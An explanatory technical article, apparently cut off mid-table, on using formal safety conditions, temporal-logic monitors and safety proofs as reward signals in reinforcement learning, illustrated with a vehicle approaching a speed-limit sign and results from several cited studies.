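# Formal safety conditions as reward signals in reinforcement learning

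## Reinforcement learning, safety conditions and monitors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, and AI companies use it to train language models. A formal safety condition is a precise statement of something a system must never do, such as exceed a speed limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns only from the reward, so it has no incentive to obey a safety condition that the reward leaves out. Researchers have therefore tried to turn safety conditions, and the programs that check them, into training signals. These include penalties, graded rewards, constraints whose weight changes during training, and corrections from a component that blocks unsafe actions.

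A vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a sign 60 m ahead, past which the speed limit is 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 3 m/s every second. In reinforcement learning, the state is the description of the situation given to the learner, here the distance to the sign and the current speed. The action is what the learner does next, which here is to brake, coast or accelerate. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action, the environment, here the road and the physics of the vehicle, produces a new state, and the learner gets a reward, which is a number calculated from a formula that the designer wrote. For the vehicle, the formula might give one point per metre covered. An episode is a complete run from a start to an end point.

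The learner tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. The discount factor sets how far ahead the learner effectively looks. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead, which is less time than this vehicle needs to slow down for the sign.

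Training typically starts from a policy that acts roughly at random. The learner runs episodes, records the return that followed each action, and adjusts the policy. Policy gradient methods change the network's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, so actions that turned out well become more probable. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, and the policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. With either method, the learner has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not look best, commonly by picking a random action in a small fraction of steps. This complicates safety because the learner isn't told what the law forbids. Unless something intervenes, it has to speed to learn that speeding is penalized. It also gathers evidence only about situations that occur in its episodes.

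### Conditions that forbid, and goals that must come about

"Never pass the limit" and "reach the destination" are different kinds of demand, and the difference decides what a checking program can report. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made it exact. Write $\sigma$ for an infinite run of the system, $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states, and $P$ for the set of runs that a condition permits. Then $P$ is a safety condition if

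$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

This means that every run that breaks the condition has a finite beginning that no continuation $\beta$ can repair, so the violation happens at an identifiable point. For example, a vehicle that passes the sign at 12 m/s has broken the limit, even if it slows down a second later.

The other kind of demand is liveness, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described in 1977 and Alpern and Schneider defined formally. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A vehicle that has driven in circles for an hour may yet arrive, so an observer can never declare that it has failed. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "drive legally until you arrive"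 splits into "do not speed before arriving" and "arrive". Adding a deadline can turn a liveness demand into a safety condition. "Arrive within ten minutes" is a safety condition because an observer can see at the end of the tenth minute that the vehicle has failed.

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety condition, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out; a parked vehicle, for example, never speeds. Training therefore needs a reward for the task alongside any signal for the safety condition. The two conflict, because every metre that the vehicle covers at 20 m/s earns points sooner but leaves less room to brake.

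A condition is formal when it is written in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that a program can decide whether a recorded run breaks it. For example, "At every moment, if the vehicle is past the sign, its speed is at most 10 m/s" is formal, but "Drive at a safe speed" is not, because it leaves "safe" undefined.

### The last place to brake

Slowing from speed $v$ to speed $w$ with brakes of strength $b$ takes a distance of $(v^2 - w^2)/2b$. For the vehicle this is (400 − 100)/6 = 50 m. The sign is 60 m away, so the vehicle can hold its speed for 10 m, or half a second, before it must brake. If it goes any further without braking, a violation is certain whatever the policy does next, although the vehicle has broken no law yet because 20 m/s is legal on that stretch of road. For example, if it brakes as hard as it can from 40 m away, it passes the sign at about 12.6 m/s.

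Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, put the general point in a phrase: "apparently safe states may be doomed by the dynamics". Their example is a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked and lethal at high speed. The set of states that are not doomed has a name, the viability kernel. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it as the set of states from which some policy avoids failure at all times, with probability one. For the vehicle at a distance $d$ before the sign, the kernel contains exactly the speeds with

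$$v^2 \le 100 + 6d.$$

The highest viable speed is 21.4 m/s at 60 m from the sign, 16.7 m/s at 30 m, and 10 m/s at the sign. Staying legal forever is equivalent to staying inside the kernel, but the car reaches the kernel boundary before it breaks the limit, and only at the kernel boundary can the policy still prevent a violation.

Massiani and colleagues call a policy safe only if it avoids failure from every state in the kernel. This is much stricter than requiring it to avoid failure from the states where training episodes begin. A policy that handles the approach at 20 m/s but mishandles it at 21 m/s from the same spot is unsafe by this definition, even if no training episode started at 21 m/s.

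Exact kernels are hard to compute for complicated systems, and random disturbances can make certainty unattainable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses a weaker version, in which a state is viable if some policy stays safe with high probability over a finite number of steps. The number of steps has to be large enough. With a horizon of one second, the vehicle would count as viable at 45 m and 20 m/s, because it cannot reach the sign in that time. The time between decisions also matters, because a vehicle whose controller acts every half second covers the whole spare 10 m between decisions.

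### What a proof covers

Verifying a system means proving that all of its possible runs satisfy the condition, whereas testing checks only some of them. Model checking, one family of verification methods, explores every execution of a finite model. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains, it either confirms the condition for all of them or produces a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks it. Theorem provers can work directly on the equations of motion and so cover infinitely many speeds and distances at once.

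In both cases the proof is about a model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a safety proof carries over to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate. The 50 m figure above assumes braking at 3 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 300/4 = 75 m and could not have slowed down in time even at the start of the example. It therefore breaks the speed limit even though the arithmetic was correct.

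In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) ran into this gap in a published case study. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following another in a single lane never hits it, for trips of any length and for reaction times and braking power that vary within bounds. The condition they derived resembles the braking calculation above. It requires that some space remain between the cars if both brake to a stop, with an allowance for the distance covered before the next decision. But the "brake" command in the case study's simulator only lowered a target speed, so a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by taking 15 m/s as its new target and speeding up. The proof does not cover such a car. In a later batch of tests, some simulated cars crashed even though they braked as the proof prescribes. These crashes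 were spurious and disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in finer time steps.

No model matches the real system exactly, so engineers also check the system while it runs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes one method, ModelPlex, which derives a monitor from the formally verified model. The monitor compares sensor readings and commands with what the model allows and starts a fail-safe action, such as stopping the robot, at the first deviation.

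### What a monitor supplies to training

A program of this kind, which reads a run step by step and reports whether the safety condition still holds, is called a monitor. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) sets out the three verdicts a monitor can give in general: every continuation of the run satisfies the condition, every continuation violates it, or the verdict is open. For some conditions, such as "every request is eventually granted", the verdict stays open forever because any finite run can still turn out either way. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that a finite run can show that a safety condition is violated but in general cannot show that it is satisfied. The speed monitor can therefore report "violated" or "not violated so far", but never "safe". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a definite verdict is permanent, which matches Alpern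 and Schneider's definition, where the bad thing is irremediable.

Some monitors must store earlier states. If the vehicle reported only its position, a monitor would need two successive readings to calculate its speed and three to check a limit on acceleration. Cano and colleagues prove the general rule that a condition on the $k$-th rate of change concerns exactly $k+1$ consecutive states.

The simplest training signal a monitor can provide is a yes-or-no verdict. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the verdict changes to "violated". This requires no knowledge beyond the condition itself, but the signal is coarse and late. It penalizes 10.1 m/s and 20 m/s equally, and it gives no penalty between the last point where the vehicle could brake in time and the sign. A vehicle that holds 20 m/s covers that stretch in 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. A penalty at the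 sign, discounted back to the last braking point, keeps 28 percent of its size with $\gamma = 0.95$ and 78 percent with $\gamma = 0.99$.

A monitor can also compute a margin, called robustness in the literature, which measures how far the run is from a violation and turns negative after one. Past the sign, the margin is 10 minus the speed, so 12 m/s gives −2 and 20 m/s gives −10, and the learner can distinguish a small excess from a large one. This margin still gives no warning as the vehicle approaches the sign. For an earlier warning, a designer can set a stricter condition, that the distance to the sign always exceeds the braking distance, and measure the margin for that condition instead. It is +10 m at the start and −5 m when the vehicle is 45 m from the sign at full speed, well before any law is broken. However, the monitor then depends on the figure used for the brakes, and therefore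 on a model.

The third possible output is a corrected action. When the policy's proposed action at the 50 m mark is to hold speed, a monitor with a fallback can substitute full braking. Such a monitor is called a safety filter, and the substitution can also serve as a training signal. It provides more information than a penalty because it identifies a permissible action. It also requires the most knowledge, since someone must already have worked out which actions keep the vehicle inside the viability kernel.

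### Two policies with the same record

All of these signals come from training runs, so they cannot distinguish between policies that act identically in training but differently elsewhere. Suppose that in every training episode the sign stands just after a bridge, and that the policy receives its position on the map and its distance to the sign. One policy learns to compare its speed with the remaining distance and brakes in time. Another learns to be slow after the bridge, because that is where the penalties fell. In training, both take the same actions in the same states, so they earn the same return and have equal margins, the monitor reports no violation for either, and a filter would correct neither. But if someone moves the sign to the near side of the bridge, the first policy brakes earlier and the second breaks the limit. The first has internalized the condition, meaning that it keeps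 to it without a penalty, monitor or filter, even in situations it did not meet in training, while the second has only learned to avoid penalties in the places where they fell. Whether a training method tends to produce the first kind of policy or the second is the central question about formal safety conditions as reward signals, and only evidence from outside the training situations can answer it.

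The car-following study shows how large the difference can be. After Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to a setting in which choosing "brake" made the car brake, they trained a new network, and it drove without fault in the simulator's ordinary traffic, where cars rarely brake hard. The researchers then made the car in front perform an emergency stop and limited the network's car to the weakest braking that the specification allows. Every run began in a state from which timely braking would have prevented a collision, but the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor that overrode its unsafe actions, the same network crashed in none. A collision log from the monitored car would therefore have contained no crashes, even though the network had not learned to brake in time.

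## Rewards from temporal logic monitors

A monitor for the speed limit needs only the vehicle's current position and speed, but other traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a vehicle that meets a red light at a junction may not enter until the light turns green. If a lorry then hides the light for a few seconds, the current situation doesn't show whether the vehicle may enter, because that depends on the last colour that was in view.

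Researchers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. A formula starts from basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as *red* or *enter*. A labelling function works out from the state which of them hold. The formula joins them with ¬ ("not"), → ("if, then") and similar connectives, and with operators for time, of which the main ones are G ("at every moment from now on") and F ("at some moment from now on"). Three examples:

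- G(*past* → *slow*) is the speed limit: whenever the vehicle is past the sign, it is slow.
- F *arrive* is the demand that the vehicle reaches its destination at some point.
- G(*red* → (¬*enter* W *green*)) is the rule for the junction.

W is the "weak until". Its left side must hold until its right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines the ordinary until, U, which also requires the right side to become true eventually. With U, a vehicle that waited forever at a light stuck on red would break the rule. The formula would also stop being a safety condition, because after any finite wait at a red light the rule could still be satisfied.

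A program can check the junction rule with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads the labels. This rule needs three states.

| Current state | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| free | red, vehicle stays out | waiting |
| free | red, vehicle enters | violated |
| free | anything else | free |
| waiting | green | free |
| waiting | not green, vehicle stays out | waiting |
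| waiting | not green, vehicle enters | violated |
| violated | anything | violated |

In an example run, the light comes into view showing red, and a lorry then hides it. The automaton moves from "free" to "waiting" at the red light and stays there while the lorry is in the way. If the vehicle enters now, the automaton moves permanently to "violated". If instead the lorry moves off and the light shows green before a second lorry hides it, the automaton is back in "free" and the vehicle may enter. The light is hidden at entry in both cases, and only the automaton's state distinguishes the legal entry from the illegal one.

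*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) replaces the environment's reward with a fixed penalty whenever the automaton is in a state from which it can no longer accept the run, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. One of its rules, for a grid world modelled on Minecraft, forbids touching lava until the learner has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The method also allows for uncertain labels, since a real detector identifies objects only with some probability. Detection errors are a weak point of every method in this family. If the detector mistakes a red light for green, the automaton moves to "free" and the learner gets no penalty for running the light.

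### Why the policy needs the automaton's state

At the junction, the policy's input includes the position, the speed and the fact that the light is hidden, but not the light's last colour. Suppose entering earns 10 points if the light was last green and loses 50 if it was last red, while staying out earns nothing. If the last colour was red in half of the training runs, entering earns −20 points on average, so the policy learns never to enter past a hidden light. If it was red in one run out of ten, the average is +4, so the policy learns always to enter and breaks the rule in a tenth of those runs. Raising the penalty to 100 changes the +4 to −1, and the policy then always stays out. No penalty can make the policy enter after green and wait after red, because it receives the same input in both cases.

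The remedy is the product construction, which adds the automaton's state $q$ to the environment's state $s$, so that the learner works with pairs $(s, q)$. If $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition table, then

$$P^{\times}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

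The environment behaves as before, and the automaton updates its state in response. The reward now depends only on the current and next pairs of environment and automaton states, as standard learning algorithms assume. The program can run the automaton alongside the environment one step at a time, so it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or store the whole product.

The enlarged state space is often manageable. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) tested a "slalom" rule, a pure safety condition that needs memory. Under this rule, a learner that has passed a place marked *p* must never pass one marked *q*, and vice versa. The environment had 38 states and the automaton had 5, so the product had at most 190. An off-the-shelf algorithm learned that the rule can be kept with probability 1, and a model checker confirmed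 this. Long formulas can produce much larger state spaces. Yang and colleagues cite a worst case in which the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The product also complicates removing the monitor after training. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy learned on the product can run in the original environment if it tracks the automaton's state and acts on it. An engineer can switch off the penalty but has to keep the automaton running, because without it the policy would lose its record of the last colour. For rules with memory, a fair test of whether a policy has internalized the condition removes the penalty and leaves the memory in place, or uses a network that has learned to store the relevant history itself.

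### Boolean and quantitative reward monitors

The automaton's verdict is still either yes or no. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compares it with a graded alternative. In both versions, the designer supplies formulas, each paired with a weight. The formulas apply to finite runs because training episodes end.

For the Boolean version, a program translates the formula into an automaton that gives a reward equal to the weight in accepting states and zero elsewhere. With a formula such as F *arrive*, the learner gets no reward until it arrives, which may take a very long time if it starts by acting at random.

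In the quantitative version, each basic statement has a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns a value $v$ into $1 - v$, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the run and "eventually" the largest. The program builds the monitor from the smallest parts of the formula upwards and gives each part a register, which is a stored number updated at every step. The reward is the value in the whole formula's register times the weight. The number of machine states grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

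One of their tasks is Cartpole, in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. The safety formula is G *balanced* with weight 4, and the value of *balanced* is

$$\frac{0.209-|\text{angle}|}{0.209},$$

or 0 if the angle exceeds 0.209 radians (12 degrees). The Boolean monitor pays 4 points per step as long as the pole is within the limit. The quantitative one pays 3.0 at an angle of 0.05 and 2.1 at 0.10, so the learner gets a warning before the pole falls. But if the pole then returns to 0.02, the reward remains at 2.1, because "always" keeps the lowest value so far. After one bad wobble, this part of the reward gives no credit for holding the pole steadier.

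This also brings back the problem of the hidden traffic light. Adalat and Belardinelli define the product by adding the machine's states to the environment's, but not the contents of the registers. The quantitative monitor's state transitions don't depend on the labels, so the whole history is in the registers. Two runs can therefore give the policy identical inputs and still earn different rewards because one of them wobbled earlier. The paper states a theorem that a policy without memory is enough on this product, but for the quantitative monitors that holds only if the registers count as part of the state.

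### Fixing the reward after a violation

Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas differently from other formulas. Their program classifies a formula as a safety formula if it contains no ordinary "until" operator once all negations apply directly to basic statements. When a run violates a safety formula, the monitor gives a fixed reward $c \le 0$ at every remaining step, regardless of what the other formulas would have contributed. For example, a vehicle that runs a red light and then reaches its destination gets no reward for arriving.

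A violation therefore loses the vehicle all the reward it could still have earned, which is a large loss at the start of an episode and a very small one at the end. With $c = 0$, running a light one step before the end loses one step's reward. In a task that subtracts a point per step until arrival, $c = 0$ would encourage violations because they stop the losses, so $c$ has to be lower than the return the policy can otherwise expect. The fixed value also gives the policy no incentive to avoid further violations after the first, since they don't reduce the return any further.

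Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents in twelve standard environments. They used tabular Q-learning for small grid worlds, with 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each, and PPO, a common policy gradient method, for control tasks, with 10 runs each. They compared both monitors with a hand-written reward, usually the one that comes with the environment. At the end of each episode they scored task completion, and they averaged these scores over training. The learner never received them.

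| Environment | Hand-written reward (%) | Boolean monitor (%) | Quantitative monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
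| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments. The gap was largest in Acrobot, where the learner has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height and a yes-or-no signal almost never fires. Frozen Lake was the exception, which contradicts the paper's claim that the quantitative version always does at least as well. The hand-written reward was ahead in nine environments.

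These figures are weak evidence about safety because the table reports task completion, not the number of violations. In Island Navigation, where the learner must reach a goal without stepping into water, the score is 0 for entering the water and otherwise measures closeness to the goal. The monitors' 20-point deficit could therefore mean that the learner entered the water or that it stopped short of the goal. The policies were also trained and scored on the same fixed layout of each grid world, so a policy that had memorized the water squares would score as well as one that had learned to avoid water.

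### "Never" and the discount factor

No finite run can confirm that a vehicle will never break a rule, so a monitor cannot give a reward for permanent safety. It can only reward each step without a violation or penalize a violation when it occurs. If the learner discounts future rewards, a late violation then lowers its return less than an early one.

Two policies can earn the same task reward but differ in their risk of a violation. Suppose the first has a 1 percent risk at the first step and none afterwards, while the second has a risk of 1 in 100,000 at every step, forever. At ten steps per second, the second breaks the rule after less than three hours on average, and over an infinite run it is certain to break it. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted penalty is 0.01 times the penalty for the first policy and about 0.001 times the penalty for the second, so the second has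 the higher return. Increasing the penalty does not change this order because it scales both expected values equally. A discount factor of 0.9999 reverses the order in this example, but Alur and colleagues prove that for any discount factor and any reward, even one that depends on the full history, there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to keep the safety condition.

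They also show that average rewards avoid the problem. The monitor gives a reward of 1 per step until a violation and 0 ever after, and the learner maximizes the long-run average reward per step. This average is 1 for a run that never violates the condition and 0 for any other, so its expected value equals the probability of staying safe forever. A later paper, cited in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), extends the translation to LTL in general. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitor gives rewards in the same pattern for a single Boolean "always" formula with $c = 0$, but they trained with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, so the average-reward result does not cover their policies.

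Hahn and colleagues studied the wider class of omega-regular objectives, which includes all LTL formulas and requirements such as "visit the green cell again and again". For these objectives, giving a point per visit can lead the learner to the wrong policy, even with average rewards. In one of their examples, one route meets the objective with probability 1, but a riskier route earns more reward on average because it brings more frequent visits if it succeeds. To fix this, they add an artificial target to the product. Every accepting transition, such as a visit to the green cell, leads to the target with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the learner maximizes the chance of reaching it. If $\zeta$ is close enough to 1, the best policy for the target is also the best for the original objective. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. If some policy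 meets the objective with probability 1, any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works.

In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), Hahn, Perez and colleagues gave an equivalent scheme that provides rewards earlier. The learner gets a point at every accepting transition and discounts by $\zeta$ only when it has earned one. For a pure safety condition, every step before a violation is accepting, so the scheme becomes ordinary discounting with one point per safe step and $\gamma = \zeta$.

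For safety conditions, the discounting problem arises only where every policy carries some risk of violation, as in the example of the two policies. If some policy can keep the condition with certainty, it receives the maximum return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and any policy that might violate the condition receives less, whatever the discount factor. This holds when the monitor is the only source of reward, but if the task also gives reward, the size of the penalty matters again.

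### What a finite amount of training can guarantee

A reward whose best policy is safe is useful only if we can tell when the learner has found that policy. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow with the number of states and actions and with the required precision, but must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

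Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles it. "No violation in the first 100 steps" qualifies, but "no violation ever" does not. Their counterexample has two actions that almost always do nothing. With a small probability $p$, one of them leads to a good state, where the run stays, and the other leads to a forbidden one. A policy that always picks the right action is safe with certainty, while one that always picks the wrong action is certain to fail in the end. Until one of the rare events happens, the learner has no evidence about which action is which. The number of samples it needs is at least

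$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also tested 15 combinations of reward schemes and learning algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues, on two "eventually" formulas. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate rose steeply as the environments became harder.

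Alur and colleagues reached the same conclusion for safety conditions as a class. They attribute it to a lack of robustness. If an action's probability of keeping the system safe falls from 1 to $1-\delta$ per step, for any $\delta > 0$, the probability of staying safe forever can drop from 1 to 0. No finite sample can rule out arbitrarily small errors of this kind. Unlike the discounting problem, this limit applies to pure safety conditions even when a perfectly safe policy exists.

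There are two main ways around it. One is to know a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur at all. For a vehicle, this would mean knowing that its brakes either never fail or fail at least once in, say, a million uses, and engineers rarely have such a figure. The other is to use a fixed number of steps $H$. Yang and colleagues' sample bound for this case contains a term that grows with $H^4$. For an hour of driving at ten decisions per second, $H$ is 36,000 and $H^4$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$, so nobody could collect the data that the guarantee requires. With a fixed horizon, a run also counts as safe if the vehicle is already too close to the sign to brake in time when the horizon ends.

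## Rewards that measure the distance to a violation

The quantitative monitors of Adalat and Belardinelli start from values between 0 and 1 that a designer assigns to each basic statement. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, works directly on measured quantities such as speeds and distances. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "speed ≤ 10 m/s", and its time operators can carry limits in seconds. Every formula has a margin as well as a truth value, and a program combines the margins of its parts much as the quantitative monitors do:

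| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge c$ | $f(x) - c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the margin of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two margins |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two margins |
| always $\varphi$, from time $a$ to $b$ | the smallest margin of $\varphi$ in that period |
| eventually $\varphi$, from time $a$ to $b$ | the largest margin of $\varphi$ in that period |

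The margin is negative when the run breaks the formula. For example, a vehicle that drives at 9, 12 and 8 m/s past the sign has margins of 1, −2 and 2, so "always at most 10 m/s" has a margin of −2.

A run's final margin is unknown until the run ends, so *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that is certain to contain it. For example, if the lowest margin so far is 2, the final margin of an "always" formula can be at most 2.

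The full speed rule, "the vehicle is before the sign, or its speed is at most 10 m/s", still gives no useful warning as the vehicle approaches the sign. Five metres before the sign, the margin is 5 whether the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s or 9 m/s. An early warning therefore requires a predictive condition that includes the braking distance.

### Early uses and the problem of memory

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) trained a robot on a margin of this kind. The robot succeeded in every trial of a task it failed to learn from a comparison reward. In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected that a single margin for a whole episode rewards or penalizes every state in it equally. They instead used short windows, 15 steps long in one experiment, and gave each state the margin computed from that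 state to the end of its window.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tested their reward on the Cartpole task. The usual reward gives a point per step while the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre. A policy can collect every point while the cart drifts slowly to one side until the episode ends. Their formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees, the cart to stay within 0.5 units, and the cart to come nearly to rest repeatedly. The learner with this reward balanced the pole for longer than the one with the usual reward, from early in training. But they plotted balancing time and reward, not drift, and their limits were much tighter than the usual ones, so the experiment does not show how much the temporal logic itself contributed.

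The margin of an "always" formula depends on the whole run, so it raises the same memory problem as the hidden traffic light. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) tested how much this matters in five simulated control tasks. The learner had to move a cart or a robot hand to one target and then to another without leaving a safe range. Some learners received the STL margin as their reward at every step and had either a record of past observations or a network with its own memory. Others received rewards from an automaton with clocks, whose state was part of their input. When the task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to a target, the learners with the raw margin did much worse, while those with the automaton still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs.

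The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so this result does not isolate the effect of the margin. Bozkurt and colleagues isolated it in another comparison in the same study, where they ran their automaton with yes-or-no transitions and with graded ones. In these tasks, the graded version generally produced larger margins, but about the same share of runs satisfied the formula.

### A margin derived from a safety proof

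In STL, an engineer has to write the predictive condition by hand. Mitsch (2024), in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, describes how the engineer can instead write only the plain condition and a model of the system, then derive the predictive condition from the safety proof. Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, turned a condition of this kind into a reward.

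They started from a model of a train protection system in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine programmed decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of the program $\alpha$. The train model repeats three steps. A speed controller picks an acceleration between full braking, $-B$, and full power, $A$. The protection system replaces this choice with full braking if the distance to the next speed limit is at most $S$. The train then moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds before the next decision. For a train at speed $v$ approaching a limit of $d$,

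$$S=\frac{v^2-d^2}{2B}+\left(\frac{A}{B}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+v\varepsilon\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second allows for full acceleration until the next decision, which is the worst choice. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, with $d = 10$ m/s, $A = B = 3$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ s, the braking distance is 50 m. In 0.1 seconds of full acceleration the vehicle covers 2.015 m, and the speed it gains adds another 2.015 m to its braking distance. It therefore needs 54.03 m, and the sign is 60 m away, so the margin is 5.97 m. If the vehicle holds its speed, the margin falls to 1.97 m after two steps and to −0.03 m after three.

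To turn the model into a monitor, Qian and Mitsch used ModelPlex. It checks whether some run of the verified model leads from the situation before a decision to the situation after it. A theorem prover does most of this work in advance and leaves a formula that contains only arithmetic, comparisons and logical connectives. A program can evaluate such a formula very quickly, which matters for a reward that it has to compute at every step of training. For the train model, the formula permits a decision in three cases:

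- The speed is at or below the current limit, more than $S$ metres remain, and the acceleration is anything from $-B$ to $A$.
- The speed is at or above the current limit, more than $S$ metres remain, and the vehicle coasts or brakes.
- At most $S$ metres remain, and the vehicle brakes fully.

Qian and Mitsch then applied the STL rules to this formula, with one change. "The vehicle brakes fully" is an equation, $a = -B$, which only one value of $a$ satisfies, so its margin is never above 0. Taking the minimum would then give at most 0, however large the margins of the other parts. They therefore leave an equation out of the minimum when it is satisfied, and otherwise count how far off it is as a negative margin. For example, coasting when full braking is due counts as −3.

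The monitor evaluates the chosen action before the vehicle moves, so the learner gets a negative signal at 54 m for holding its speed, when it can still brake in time. A penalty at the sign would come about 27 steps later.

Mitsch writes that a negative margin means the action will inevitably lead to a violation unless a safe fallback replaces it. This is slightly too strong in the example, where a vehicle that coasts for one step at 54 m still has 52 m left and needs 50. A positive margin can also be misleading. At 40 m and 20 m/s, full braking satisfies the third case with a margin of 14.03, yet the vehicle will pass the sign at 12.6 m/s. The proof covers only vehicles that have followed the model from a safe start.

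### Three rewards on one road

Qian and Mitsch tested the margin in LongiControl, a simulator in which a vehicle should drive as fast as the posted limits allow. Its standard reward has penalties for slow driving, energy use, abrupt changes in acceleration, and speeding. They replaced the speeding penalty with one of three signals:

- The *logical constraint reward* adds nothing while the monitor is satisfied. After a violation, it adds the margin minus 1, so a margin of −0.03 costs 1.03 points. The extra point makes even a slight violation outweigh the largest penalty from the other terms.
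- The *scaled* version stretches the parts of the margin that concern speed. Exceeding the limit by 2 m/s counts as −8 and by 10 m/s as −1,000, because the program cubes the excess.
- The *potential-based* version adds the change in the margin from one decision to the next, a form of reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

The road had a speed limit of 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h up to 500 m, 40 km/h up to 750 m and 50 km/h after that. The learner chose an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every 0.1 seconds. In configuration 1, the monitor received the next speed limit and its position. In configuration 2, the researchers deliberately gave the monitor a different reading of the limit.

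| Reward | Configuration | Epochs to convergence | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LongiControl reward | none | 3,000 | not stated |
| Logical constraint | 1 | 1,250 | some agents, where the next limit was lower |
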